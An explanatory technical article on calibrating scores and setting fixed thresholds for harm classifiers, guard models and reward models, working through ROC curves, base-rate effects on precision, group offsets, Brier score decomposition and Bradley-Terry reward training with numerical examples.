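# Score calibration and fixed thresholds for reward models and harm classifiers

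## Scores, thresholds and error rates

Developers of large language models often use a second model to give texts a numerical score. A harm classifier gives higher scores to texts that are more likely to be harmful. A reward model gives higher scores to better responses to a prompt, and is usually trained on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is to set a threshold, a fixed cutoff that is the same for every input. This works only if a given score, such as 0.7, means roughly the same thing across texts.

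### Decisions that need an absolute score

Blocking is the clearest case. A guard model is a harm classifier built from a language model, and it gives a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the guard model checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If the verdict is "unsafe", the system rejects the message or withholds the reply. The system has no other texts to compare each one with, so the decision depends on that text's score alone.

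Other systems use two thresholds and send whatever falls between them to a more careful check. The screen for harmful requests in *CT0* (2026), a paper on a transformer for cybersecurity, takes about 8 milliseconds per request and passes requests that score from 0.3 to 0.7 to a slower classifier that generates its verdict. *SIRF* (2026) describes a content-risk system in production, where a model rechecks traffic that a simpler model has already caught. It escalates cases it scores as bad with high confidence, about a tenth of the total, releases those it scores as good with high confidence, and leaves the rest in the existing process. The developers set no threshold for the undecided "Gray" class because its scores cluster in the middle of the range, where no cutoff separates the cases usefully.

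Reward model scores must meet the same requirement when engineers use them to decide which responses to keep for training. Suppose a reward model gives scores of 1.2 and 0.4 to two answers to one question, and 3.1 and 2.5 to two answers to another. A rule that keeps everything above 2 keeps only the answers to the second question. This is correct if those answers really are better, but a mistake if the model scores every answer to the second question two points too high.

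Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt is much easier, because only the order of their scores matters. A score of 1.2 beats 0.4, and 3.1 beats 2.5, whatever the general level of the scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that an offset, an amount added to every score for one prompt, never changes the order of the answers to that prompt but can change which responses survive when a developer filters a whole dataset. The paper studies filters that keep a fixed share of the pool, 30 percent in its main analysis. The pool's scores determine the threshold for such a filter, which needs scores that are comparable across prompts just as much as a fixed threshold does.

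### Error rates and the ROC curve

A harm classifier with a threshold flags some texts and passes the others, so it can pass harmful texts or flag harmless ones. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and the base rate is the share of all texts that are harmful. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, but TPR and FPR do not, because TPR is calculated only from harmful texts and FPR only from harmless ones.

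Each threshold produces one pair of TPR and FPR, its operating point. On a public set of requests written to evade filters, the fast screen in *CT0* had a TPR of 88.9% and an FPR of 6.7% at a threshold of 0.3. At 0.2, the TPR rose to 95.5% and the FPR to 16.2%, although the model and its scores were the same. Which point is preferable depends on how much harm is done by missing an attack and by wrongly refusing a user, which the scores don't measure.

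The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all the operating points a model can reach, with FPR along the bottom and TPR up the side. A small example from radiology shows how to build one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the ratings of a single reader who looked at 109 CT images, 51 of them abnormal and 58 normal, and marked each from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Treating the rating as a score gives these operating points:

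| Threshold | Abnormal images flagged (TPR) | Normal images flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating 5 | 33 of 51 (65%) | 2 of 58 (3%) |
| Rating 4 or above | 44 of 51 (86%) | 13 of 58 (22%) |
| Rating 3 or above | 46 of 51 (90%) | 19 of 58 (33%) |
| Rating 2 or above | 48 of 51 (94%) | 25 of 58 (43%) |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 adds eleven correctly flagged abnormal images and eleven false alarms. Lowering it again to 3 adds two more correct flags and six more false alarms.

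The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number, the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Hanley and McNeil's data contain 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image. Counting 1 for each pair in which the abnormal image has the higher rating and ½ for each tie gives a total of 2,642, so the AUROC is 2,642 / 2,958, or 0.893. It would be 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

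AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Compressing every score into the range between 0.90 and 0.91 without changing their order would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 would then flag everything. A model can therefore have a high AUROC and still do badly at the one threshold a system applies.

### Calibration

Calibration concerns the values themselves. It is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: if the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. For a harm classifier whose score is a probability, the condition is

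P(harmful | score = p) = p, for every value p that the score can take.

If a harm classifier is calibrated, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. This definition applies only to scores meant as probabilities. A guard model can produce such a score from the relative weight its underlying language model gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe". A reward model's raw output may be −3 or 12, so someone has to map it to a probability before assessing its calibration.

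A calibrated classifier can be useless, because calibration doesn't require it to score harmful messages higher than harmless ones. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard example, a classifier that returns the base rate for every input. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that always outputs 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all its scores are tied. A model can also rank messages well without being calibrated.

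Exact calibration is impossible to verify on a finite sample, because hardly any two texts have exactly the same score. The usual estimate is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins of similar confidence. For n predictions in M bins B₁ to B_M of equal width,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in the bin, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Confidence here means confidence in the verdict. A text with a harm score of 0.1 gets the verdict "safe" with confidence 0.9, and so with two possible verdicts confidence never falls below 0.5.

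Take an invented guard model that has given 100 verdicts, and five bins, of which the lowest two are empty for the reason just given:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 70 | 0.95 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.12, or 12%. The top bin contributes 0.105 of this. The model is overconfident there, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 80%.

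A system can have an ECE of zero even when its scores are miscalibrated, because this form of the measure pools "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. For example, a system might score half of its texts 0.1 and the other half 0.9, when 20% of the low-scoring texts and all of the high-scoring texts are harmful. Every verdict then has a confidence of 0.9. The "safe" verdicts are right 80% of the time and the "unsafe" verdicts 100% of the time, so the average accuracy is 90%. This matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero, although the system lets through twice as many harmful texts as its low scores imply.

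Papers on harm detection also use "calibration" to mean choosing a threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it would otherwise refuse, and describes "calibrating" a threshold on a set of harmless prompts. This involves scoring the prompts, picking a target FPR α, and placing the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 1%, ten of them score above the threshold. The scores need not be probabilities and could be distances or gradient similarities on any scale. "Threshold setting" is a better name for this, and the prompts are threshold-setting data, though many papers call them a calibration set. Checking whether the target holds with real users requires measuring the FPR in use, called the realised FPR.

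If scores are calibrated probabilities, an operator can calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of error is, without fixing a target FPR. Let m be how bad it is to miss a harmful text and w how bad it is to block a harmless one. Blocking a text with score p is worthwhile when p × m exceeds (1 − p) × w, so the threshold is w / (w + m). If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the system should block everything that scores above 0.1. If the model is overconfident, this formula gives the wrong threshold.

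### Why harm filters run at low false-positive rates

Most of what people send to a chatbot is harmless. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise safety concerns such as psychosis or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". When harmful conversations are this rare, even a classifier with a low false positive rate can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

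Suppose a filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% reads 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1% are harmful. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 900 / (900 + 9,990), or about 8%. A moderator who reviews the flagged messages reads about twelve for each harmful one. If the system blocks flagged messages automatically, it blocks about eleven harmless messages for every harmful one.

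With π for the base rate, the general formula is

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

The same filter has a precision of 48% if 1% of messages are harmful, 91% if 10% are, and 99% on a test set that is half harmful. Its AUROC is identical in every case. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does a similar calculation for defences against deceptive interactions, and also shows how much a lower FPR improves precision. If a defence stops 90% of attacks at a base rate of 0.1% and interferes with only one harmless interaction in a thousand, its precision is 47.4%. Cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% therefore improves precision about as much as a tenfold rise in the base rate. Raising the TPR in the example above from 90% to 100% would add less than one percentage point. This is why operators run harm filters at low FPRs, even if the filters then miss some harm. Tehabsim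 and colleagues use 1% as their stricter, deployment-oriented setting, but by this arithmetic even 1% is lenient when only one message in a thousand is harmful.

Published precision figures can mislead badly for the same reason. When *CT0* sends its middle band of scores to the slower classifier, the combined system reaches a precision of 98.4%. But the test contains 2,000 harmful requests and only 210 harmless ones, and the FPR is 14.8%. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a precision of about 0.6%. This overstates the problem somewhat, because the 210 harmless requests are adversarial too, and ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false flags.

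A filter's false positive rate (FPR) depends on the kind of harmless text it is measured on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters that guard a chatbot against jailbreaks, reports an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder science test. An operator who serves chemists would therefore see a very different FPR from an operator of a general chatbot, even with the same filter.

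Low rates are also hard to establish from small samples. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, found that the detector for gambling-related harm flagged none of the harmless texts in a balanced set of 236, so its observed precision was 100%. With so few texts, however, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR extends up to 3.2%. A conservative estimate of precision at a base rate of 1%, using this upper limit for the FPR and the lower limit of the interval for the TPR, is 20%. The detector missed 14.4% of the harmful texts in the same test, although its risk score had an AUROC of 1.000.

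## Why good ranking does not guarantee a good single threshold

The gambling detector in *SITO* ranks texts so well that a lower threshold would catch nearly all the harmful ones and flag almost no harmless ones. Its only fault was the position of its threshold. Other classifiers have no good operating point at any single threshold, even though their scores have a high AUROC or rank perfectly within each kind of text.

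### What one correction for all scores can change

Suppose an operator passes every score through the same strictly increasing function g, so that a higher score always stays higher. Doubling every score is such a function, and so is adding 3. For any score s and threshold t,

s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t).

The threshold g(t) on the new scores therefore flags the same texts as t did on the old ones. The available operating points are the same, so the ROC curve and AUROC do not change. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) lists this invariance among the basic properties of ROC analysis and concludes that AUROC measures only the "potential" predictive ability of a score.

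*CT0* reports an operating point for its fast screen at a threshold of 0.3. If every score were halved, that operating point would move to 0.15, and a threshold left at 0.3 would give the error rates previously found at 0.6. A global correction like this changes the error rates at a given threshold, but not which combinations of error rates the classifier can achieve. Temperature scaling, a common correction for the probabilities of guard models, has the same limitation when the model chooses between only two verdicts.

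Scores with the wrong values but the right order are therefore easy to repair. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of a text as independent. Their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 but tend to put examples in the right order, and Elkan recommends finding a threshold by experiment. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe a method that does this by cross-validation, trying out thresholds on labelled data. The method needs only an accurate ranking.

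A good ranking within each group of texts is not enough for a single threshold, because the ranking has to be accurate across all the texts the threshold will apply to.

### Offsets between groups

Take ten texts in two groups, which might be two languages or two topics:

| Group | Scores of harmless texts | Scores of harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.85, 0.9 |

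The AUROC is 1 in each group, because every harmful text scores above every harmless one. Pooling the groups gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a harmful and a harmless text. The classifier gets 18 of them right. The other six pair a harmful text from A with a harmless one from B, and it gets all of those wrong, so the pooled AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75. No threshold separates the pool:

| Threshold | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
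|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.55 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.38 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

An operator who wants to catch everything has to block half of the harmless texts.

Subtracting 0.45 from the scores in group B moves its harmless texts to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 and its harmful ones to 0.40 and 0.45. A threshold of 0.38 now classifies all ten texts correctly. The correction doesn't have to be exact, since some threshold will work after subtracting any amount between 0.40 and 0.55. It succeeds where a global correction fails because it treats the groups differently, so it can change the order of texts from different groups.

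A formula from Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, shows where the lost AUROC went. Write AUROC(a, b) for the probability that a random harmful text from group a scores above a random harmless text from group b. Then

pooled AUROC = Σₐ Σ_b P(group a | harmful) × P(group b | harmless) × AUROC(a, b).

In the example, all four weights are ¼. Three of the AUROCs are 1, and the fourth, which compares harmful texts from A with harmless texts from B, is 0.

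The drop in pooled AUROC grows with the number of groups. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that ranks texts perfectly within each of K equally large groups but ranks texts from different groups purely by group, which gets half of the cross-group comparisons right. The pooled AUROC is therefore ½ + 1/(2K), or 0.75 for two groups and 0.55 for ten. Reward models are an extreme case because every prompt can form its own group, and the usual training loss (the Bradley-Terry loss) compares only responses to the same prompt.

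Benchmarks often report the average of the AUROCs for each dataset. In the example above, this average is 1 and does not reflect the offset. Movahhedrad and colleagues consider the average appropriate when a system uses the ranking only within each task. For a system with one threshold for everything, the relevant figure is the pooled AUROC, which depends on how the texts are split between the groups. If group A made up 90% of the texts instead of half, with the same share of harmful texts in each group, the pooled AUROC would be 0.91.

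Movahhedrad and colleagues also looked for the effect in real scores. They used 11,019 saved answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B on four question-answering tasks, with scores from 35 methods for estimating each answer's uncertainty. They compared all 595 pairs of methods by AUROC, which measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On held-out data, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs. In 66 of these pairs, the consistent winner had the lower AUROC when the tasks were pooled in certain proportions. Replacing each score with its approximate rank within its task removed all 66 reversals, which suggests that differences between tasks in the general level and spread of scores caused them.

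The size of this effect is uncertain. Most of the answer labels came from simple text matching. When the researchers checked 62 reversals from the other half of the data under three definitions of a correct answer, only 13 held up under all three. The effect was also much rarer in their second test, on an image classifier. In 15 of 18 comparisons there, the same score won in all four families of image corruption, and none of these winners lost under any mix of the four. When the researchers divided the images into 15 types of corruption instead, the same score won in every type in 14 comparisons. Ten of these winners held up under every mix, one lost by at least 0.05 under some mix, and the results for the other three were inconclusive.

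DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents, is an example closer to moderation. Its score measures how much of an agent's reply overlaps with the records the agent has read. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested it on emails written by the model gpt-6-luna, with a threshold of 0.5. Among harmless replies, it flagged none of 48 ordinary acknowledgements, 37 of 48 replies to users who had asked for a quotation, and 31 of 48 replies to users who had asked for a template to be reused. At the same threshold, it missed 8 of the 19 replies that passed on a working copy of the test instruction.

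A request for a quotation raises this score without making the reply more dangerous, much as membership of group B does in the invented example. Raising the threshold for all replies worked poorly. When Xiao chose a higher threshold that none of 192 harmless replies reached, the filter caught only 1 of the 19 harmful replies. It still flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies to requests with new wording and source formats. A separate offset for quotation requests might remove many of the false flags, but the filter's score does not take the user's request into account.

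### When an offset carries information

Subtracting 0.45 was right in the first example because the offset carried no information about harm. Two of the five texts were harmful in each group, so the higher scores in B reflected something else. Groups can also differ in how dangerous they really are. Suppose a classifier can recognise only the topic of a text and gives every text on that topic the same score:

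| Group | Texts | Harmful | Score of every text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| D | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |

The AUROC is 0.5 within each group because every text in a group has the same score. The pooled AUROC is 0.775, and a threshold of 0.5 catches 60 of the 70 harmful texts while flagging 40 of the 130 harmless ones. If an operator tried to remove the difference between the groups by subtracting 0.5 from group D's scores, every text would score 0.1 and the classifier could no longer separate harmful texts from harmless ones. Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that alignment between groups "can discard useful group risk information".

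An operator can't tell from the scores alone which kind of offset is present, and needs labelled texts from each group to check whether texts with the same score are equally likely to be harmful in both. In C and D, the scores match the observed frequencies, so the offset should stay. In A and B, no increasing function can map the scores to the observed frequencies, because a harmful text in A scores 0.4 and a harmless one in B scores 0.8.

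### A tail of harmless texts with high scores

A classifier can also have a high pooled AUROC and still be useless at a low FPR. Suppose 5% of harmless texts score 1, the other 95% score 0, and every harmful text scores 0.5. A random harmful text beats a random harmless one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. The available operating points are:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0% | 0% |
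| Above 0.5, up to 1 | 0% | 5% |
| Above 0, up to 0.5 | 100% | 5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a classifier scores every harmful message between 0.5 and 0.6, 5% of harmless messages above 0.6, and the rest below 0.5. Its AUC is 0.95, but its true positive rate (TPR) is zero at any false positive rate (FPR) below 5%. In a million messages of which 0.1% are harmful, a threshold of 0.5 flags all 1,000 harmful messages and 49,950 harmless ones, a precision of about 2%. A threshold of 0.6 flags only the 49,950 harmless messages.

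AUROC is a poor guide here because it averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%, while a harm filter works in a small corner at the left. A simple bound shows how little a high average guarantees in that corner. Let T be the highest TPR available at an FPR of at most α, and assume that no harmful text has exactly the same score as a harmless one. To the left of α the ROC curve is never higher than T, and to the right it is never higher than 1. The area is therefore at most αT + (1 − α), and rearranging gives

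T ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / α.

When the right-hand side is negative, the AUROC guarantees nothing. The guaranteed TPRs are:

| AUROC | At an FPR of 5% | At an FPR of 1% | At an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

These are worst cases, and most classifiers do better than the bound. But an AUROC of 0.999 does not guarantee any minimum TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, and tests of jailbreak detectors have found low TPRs despite high AUROCs.

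An offset on a small group produces a similar tail. If A makes up 90% of the texts in the earlier example and B only 10%, the pooled AUROC is still high, at 0.91. But the harmless texts in B all score higher than the harmful ones in A, so at any FPR below 10% the filter catches only the harmful texts in B, a TPR of 10%. An operator who knows which group each text belongs to can subtract the offset. Otherwise, separating the tail from the harmful texts requires new information about the highest-scoring texts, which a second check such as the one in *SIRF* can provide.

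### Thresholds from costs

Elkan's rule sets the threshold for calibrated probabilities at w / (w + m), where w is the loss from a wrong block and m is the loss from a miss. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so they can be in any unit. This simple form assumes that correct decisions incur no loss.

In practice, correct decisions often cost something too. For example, a platform may pay a moderator to read every flagged text, including the harmful ones. The threshold is still w/(w + m) if w is the extra cost of flagging a harmless text rather than passing it, and m is the extra cost of passing a harmful text rather than flagging it. Suppose passing a harmful text costs 50, withholding a harmless one costs 4, and each review costs 1. Then w is 4 + 1 = 5 and m is 50 − 1 = 49, so the threshold is 5/54, or about 0.093. Without the cost of review, it would be 4/54, or about 0.074.

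The rule also shows that one threshold can be wrong even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, because some errors are worse than others. Elkan's example is credit card fraud. Refusing a fraudulent purchase gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above 3.8%. A harm filter has the same problem if it gives one overall probability of harm to both insults and instructions for making weapons, because its single threshold is then a compromise between two that should differ.

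### Correcting for a new base rate

A probability of harm depends on how common harm is, and developers often train harm classifiers on data with far more harmful texts than real traffic contains. The probabilities are then too high, but they are simple to correct if the new base rate is known. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text x is harmful are

P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)],

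where π is the base rate. If the second factor is the same in training and in use, only the first needs replacing. Writing π for the base rate in training and π′ for the one in use,

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) give this correction for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* and call it well known. Elkan proves the two-class version.

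Suppose a classifier that was calibrated on a half-harmful training set gives a message a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one message in a thousand is harmful in use, correcting for that base rate reduces the odds to 9/999, a probability of harm of about 0.9%. An operator for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block should flag everything above a true probability of 0.1, which is a threshold of 0.991 on the uncorrected scores. Applying 0.1 directly to those scores would flag messages with a probability of harm as low as about 0.01%. The correction shows where to set the threshold, but because it is an increasing function of the score, it does not change the AUROC or the available operating points.

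When the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled scores. They start from the training base rate, correct every score for it, use the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. For example, a classifier calibrated on data in which half the texts were harmful might give 18 of 100 new texts a score of 0.9 and the other 82 a score of 0.1. The average score is 0.244. Correcting the original scores for a base rate of 24.4% lowers the average to 0.162, the next round gives 0.132, and the estimates approach 0.10. At that base rate, a text with a score of 0.9 has a 50% chance of being harmful.

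The researchers tested the procedure with a neural network trained on artificial data, with 500 examples from each of two classes. On test sets in which the first class made up 10% of the examples, the network classified 90.1% correctly without a correction, 93.6% with the estimated base rate and 94.0% with the true one. The estimated base rate averaged 14.7%, compared with the true 10%. An error of several percentage points mattered little in this test, but a harm filter may face a base rate of 0.1%, and an error of that size would be many times larger than the base rate itself.

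The correction also assumes that harmful texts have the same distribution in training and in use, and that harmless texts do too. This holds when only the base rate changes, but not when a filter moves from ordinary users to chemists, because chemists write different kinds of harmless texts, which changes the FPR.

### Calibrated scores that mislead

A classifier that gives the base rate to every text is calibrated, but it can't separate harmful texts from harmless ones, so under the cost rule it flags either everything or nothing. Calibration over all texts together can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose 2,000 texts have a score of 0.3. Of the 1,000 in English, 100 are harmful, and of the 1,000 in another language, 500 are harmful. In total, 600 of the 2,000 texts are harmful, or 30%, so the score is calibrated overall. But it is too high for the English texts, of which 10%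 are harmful, and too low for the others, of which 50% are harmful.

If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 0.2 and the system blocks all 2,000 texts. Counting each wrong block as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 4, blocking the English texts gives a loss of 900 from 900 wrong blocks. Letting them through would have given a loss of 400 from 100 misses. No check on the pooled scores could reveal this, because the pooled frequency matches the score.

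The stronger requirement is calibration within each group:

P(harmful | score = p, group = a) = P(harmful | score = p, group = b) = p.

Scores that are calibrated within each group lead to the decision with the lowest expected loss in every group, as far as the score allows, if the loss from each type of error is the same for all texts. Error rates can still differ between groups. In groups C and D above, the scores are calibrated within each group, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every harmless text in D and none in C.

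Kallus and Zhou found such a disparity in data on criminal defendants from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They trained a model whose scores were well calibrated for both Black and white defendants. Within groups, its AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). Across groups, however, it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently only 60.4% of the time. With the groups swapped, the figure was 81.3%. An operator who wants equal FPRs for all users therefore needs more than calibrated scores, and may have to give up the single threshold.

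### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score measures errors in values and errors in ranking together. It is the average of (p − y)² over all texts, where y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three terms in 1973, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Suppose the classifier uses a limited number of distinct scores. Let nₖ of the N texts have the score pₖ, let fₖ be the share of these that are harmful, and let π be the base rate. Then

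Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − π)² + π(1 − π).

The first term measures miscalibration and is zero if every score matches the observed frequency. The second measures discrimination, meaning how far the observed frequencies differ from the base rate. It is zero for a classifier that gives every text the same score. The third depends only on the base rate, so no classifier can change it.

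Siegert's derivation compares the classifier with two others. One replaces every score pₖ with the observed frequency fₖ, and the other gives every text the base rate. The miscalibration term is how much the Brier score improves when the observed frequencies replace the classifier's scores. The discrimination term is how much better the Brier score is with the observed frequencies than with the base rate.

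The 200 texts in groups C and D, which have a base rate of 0.35, show how different corrections affect the terms. The third term is 0.2275 under every correction.

| Scores for C and D | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.6 (original) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.165 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 (0.3 added to every score) | 0.09 | 0.0625 | 0.255 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 (base rate for every text) | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |
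| 0.1 and 0.1 (0.5 subtracted from D) | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.290 |

Adding 0.3 to every score damages only the calibration, and subtracting 0.3 repairs it. But if both groups get the same score, no adjustment to that score can restore the difference between them. Zhu and Ebert likewise say that statistical correction of weather forecasts can always fix reliability (their word for calibration) but can't improve resolution (their word for discrimination). The table also shows that the total Brier score can mislead, since the scores of 0.4 and 0.9 have a worse total than a constant 0.35 but can still separate the groups.

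The Brier score also covers far more thresholds than a filter uses. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains that it averages the loss from a classifier's decisions over every threshold from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. The paper recommends plotting the loss at each threshold as a Murphy curve. At a threshold of 0.5, the original scores and those with 0.3 added flag the same texts, so the filter makes the same decisions despite the different Brier scores. At 0.2, the original scores flag only group D, while the shifted ones flag everything. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong block, adding 0.3 raises the loss at this threshold from 80 units to 130.

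The split also does not reliably reveal a bad tail. In the tail example, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, Murphy's discrimination term reaches its maximum of 0.25. His method replaces each score with the observed frequency of harmful texts at that score, so it turns the score of 1 into 0 and separates the classes perfectly. Dimitriadis and colleagues don't allow corrections that reverse the order of two scores. Their method merges the scores of 0.5 and 1 into one value, and the discrimination term falls only to 0.226, about 90% of the maximum. Like the AUROC, it gives little indication that the TPR is zero at every FPR below 5%.

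### Counting errors at the threshold itself

The only direct way to learn the error rates at a threshold is to apply it to labelled texts and count the errors. Published figures don't always come from such a count. Xiao recomputed the results for 21 published versions of DonkeyRail and found that all 21 sets of error rates were wrong. The software had listed the points of the ROC curve with their thresholds and looked up 0.5. If 0.5 wasn't in the list, it estimated the rates by linear interpolation between the two nearest thresholds.

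The largest error Xiao describes is in a version of the classifier that makes a single yes-or-no split on one measure of text overlap. It can produce only two scores, so every threshold between them leads to the same decisions. A threshold at the high score flags 1.5% of harmless texts, and one at the low score flags all of them. A straight line between those points passes through about 50% near the middle, which matches the published false positive rate of 50.0% at a threshold of 0.5. A direct count shows that the classifier flags 23 of 1,500 harmless texts, or 1.5%, with a true positive rate of 99.7%.

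A version with three features and a much wider spread of scores had only a small error, an FPR of 2.2% instead of the correct 1.9%. Counting changed the FPR in 19 of the 21 versions, and either the FPR or the TPR in all 21. The three-feature version's AUROC stayed at 0.998 because the mistake affected only the rates at the threshold, not the ranking.

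## Reward models that select answers from many prompts

Training itself can give a reward model's scores the offsets that make a single threshold unreliable. The usual training pairs only compare answers to the same prompt, so a model can learn to rank the answers to each prompt well without learning whether a score of 2 for a poem indicates the same quality as a score of 2 for tax advice.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes rejection sampling, in which a language model writes many answers to each prompt (often 10 to 30), a reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the best ones. Engineers can keep the top answer to each prompt or the K highest-scoring answers across all prompts. The two rules pick the same answer when there is only one prompt and K = 1. With many prompts, only the second rule depends on how scores compare between prompts.

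### What training on pairs leaves open

A typical reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If y⁺ is the answer that the human judge chose and y⁻ the one the judge rejected, the model gives the probability of that choice as

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

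A lead of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of the Bradley-Terry loss,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Now add to every score an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The difference between the two scores becomes

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

so the loss stays exactly the same. The function c can be anything, for example 5 for every chemistry question and −40 for every prompt with an odd number of words. Benchmarks that compare answers to the same prompt can't detect it either, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add that it cancels out when developers compare the average scores of two language models on identical prompts.

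Better probabilities don't remove this freedom. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly offers four answers to a prompt and asks which is best. They turned the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers:

P(answer i is best | x) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ).

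If four answers to a prompt score 1, 0, 0 and 0, a softmax gives the first a 48% chance of being the best. Adding 5 to all four scores multiplies every term in the softmax by e⁵, which cancels, so the chance is still 48%. Doubling the original scores raises it to 71%. Calibrating these probabilities therefore constrains the differences between the scores for a prompt, but not their overall level.

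Thies and colleagues found that models with lower calibration error tended to rank higher on the benchmark. The relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that because one small mistake can make a mathematical answer wrong, a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics. A reward model could rank first in both accuracy and calibration and still have an arbitrary offset in its scores for each prompt.

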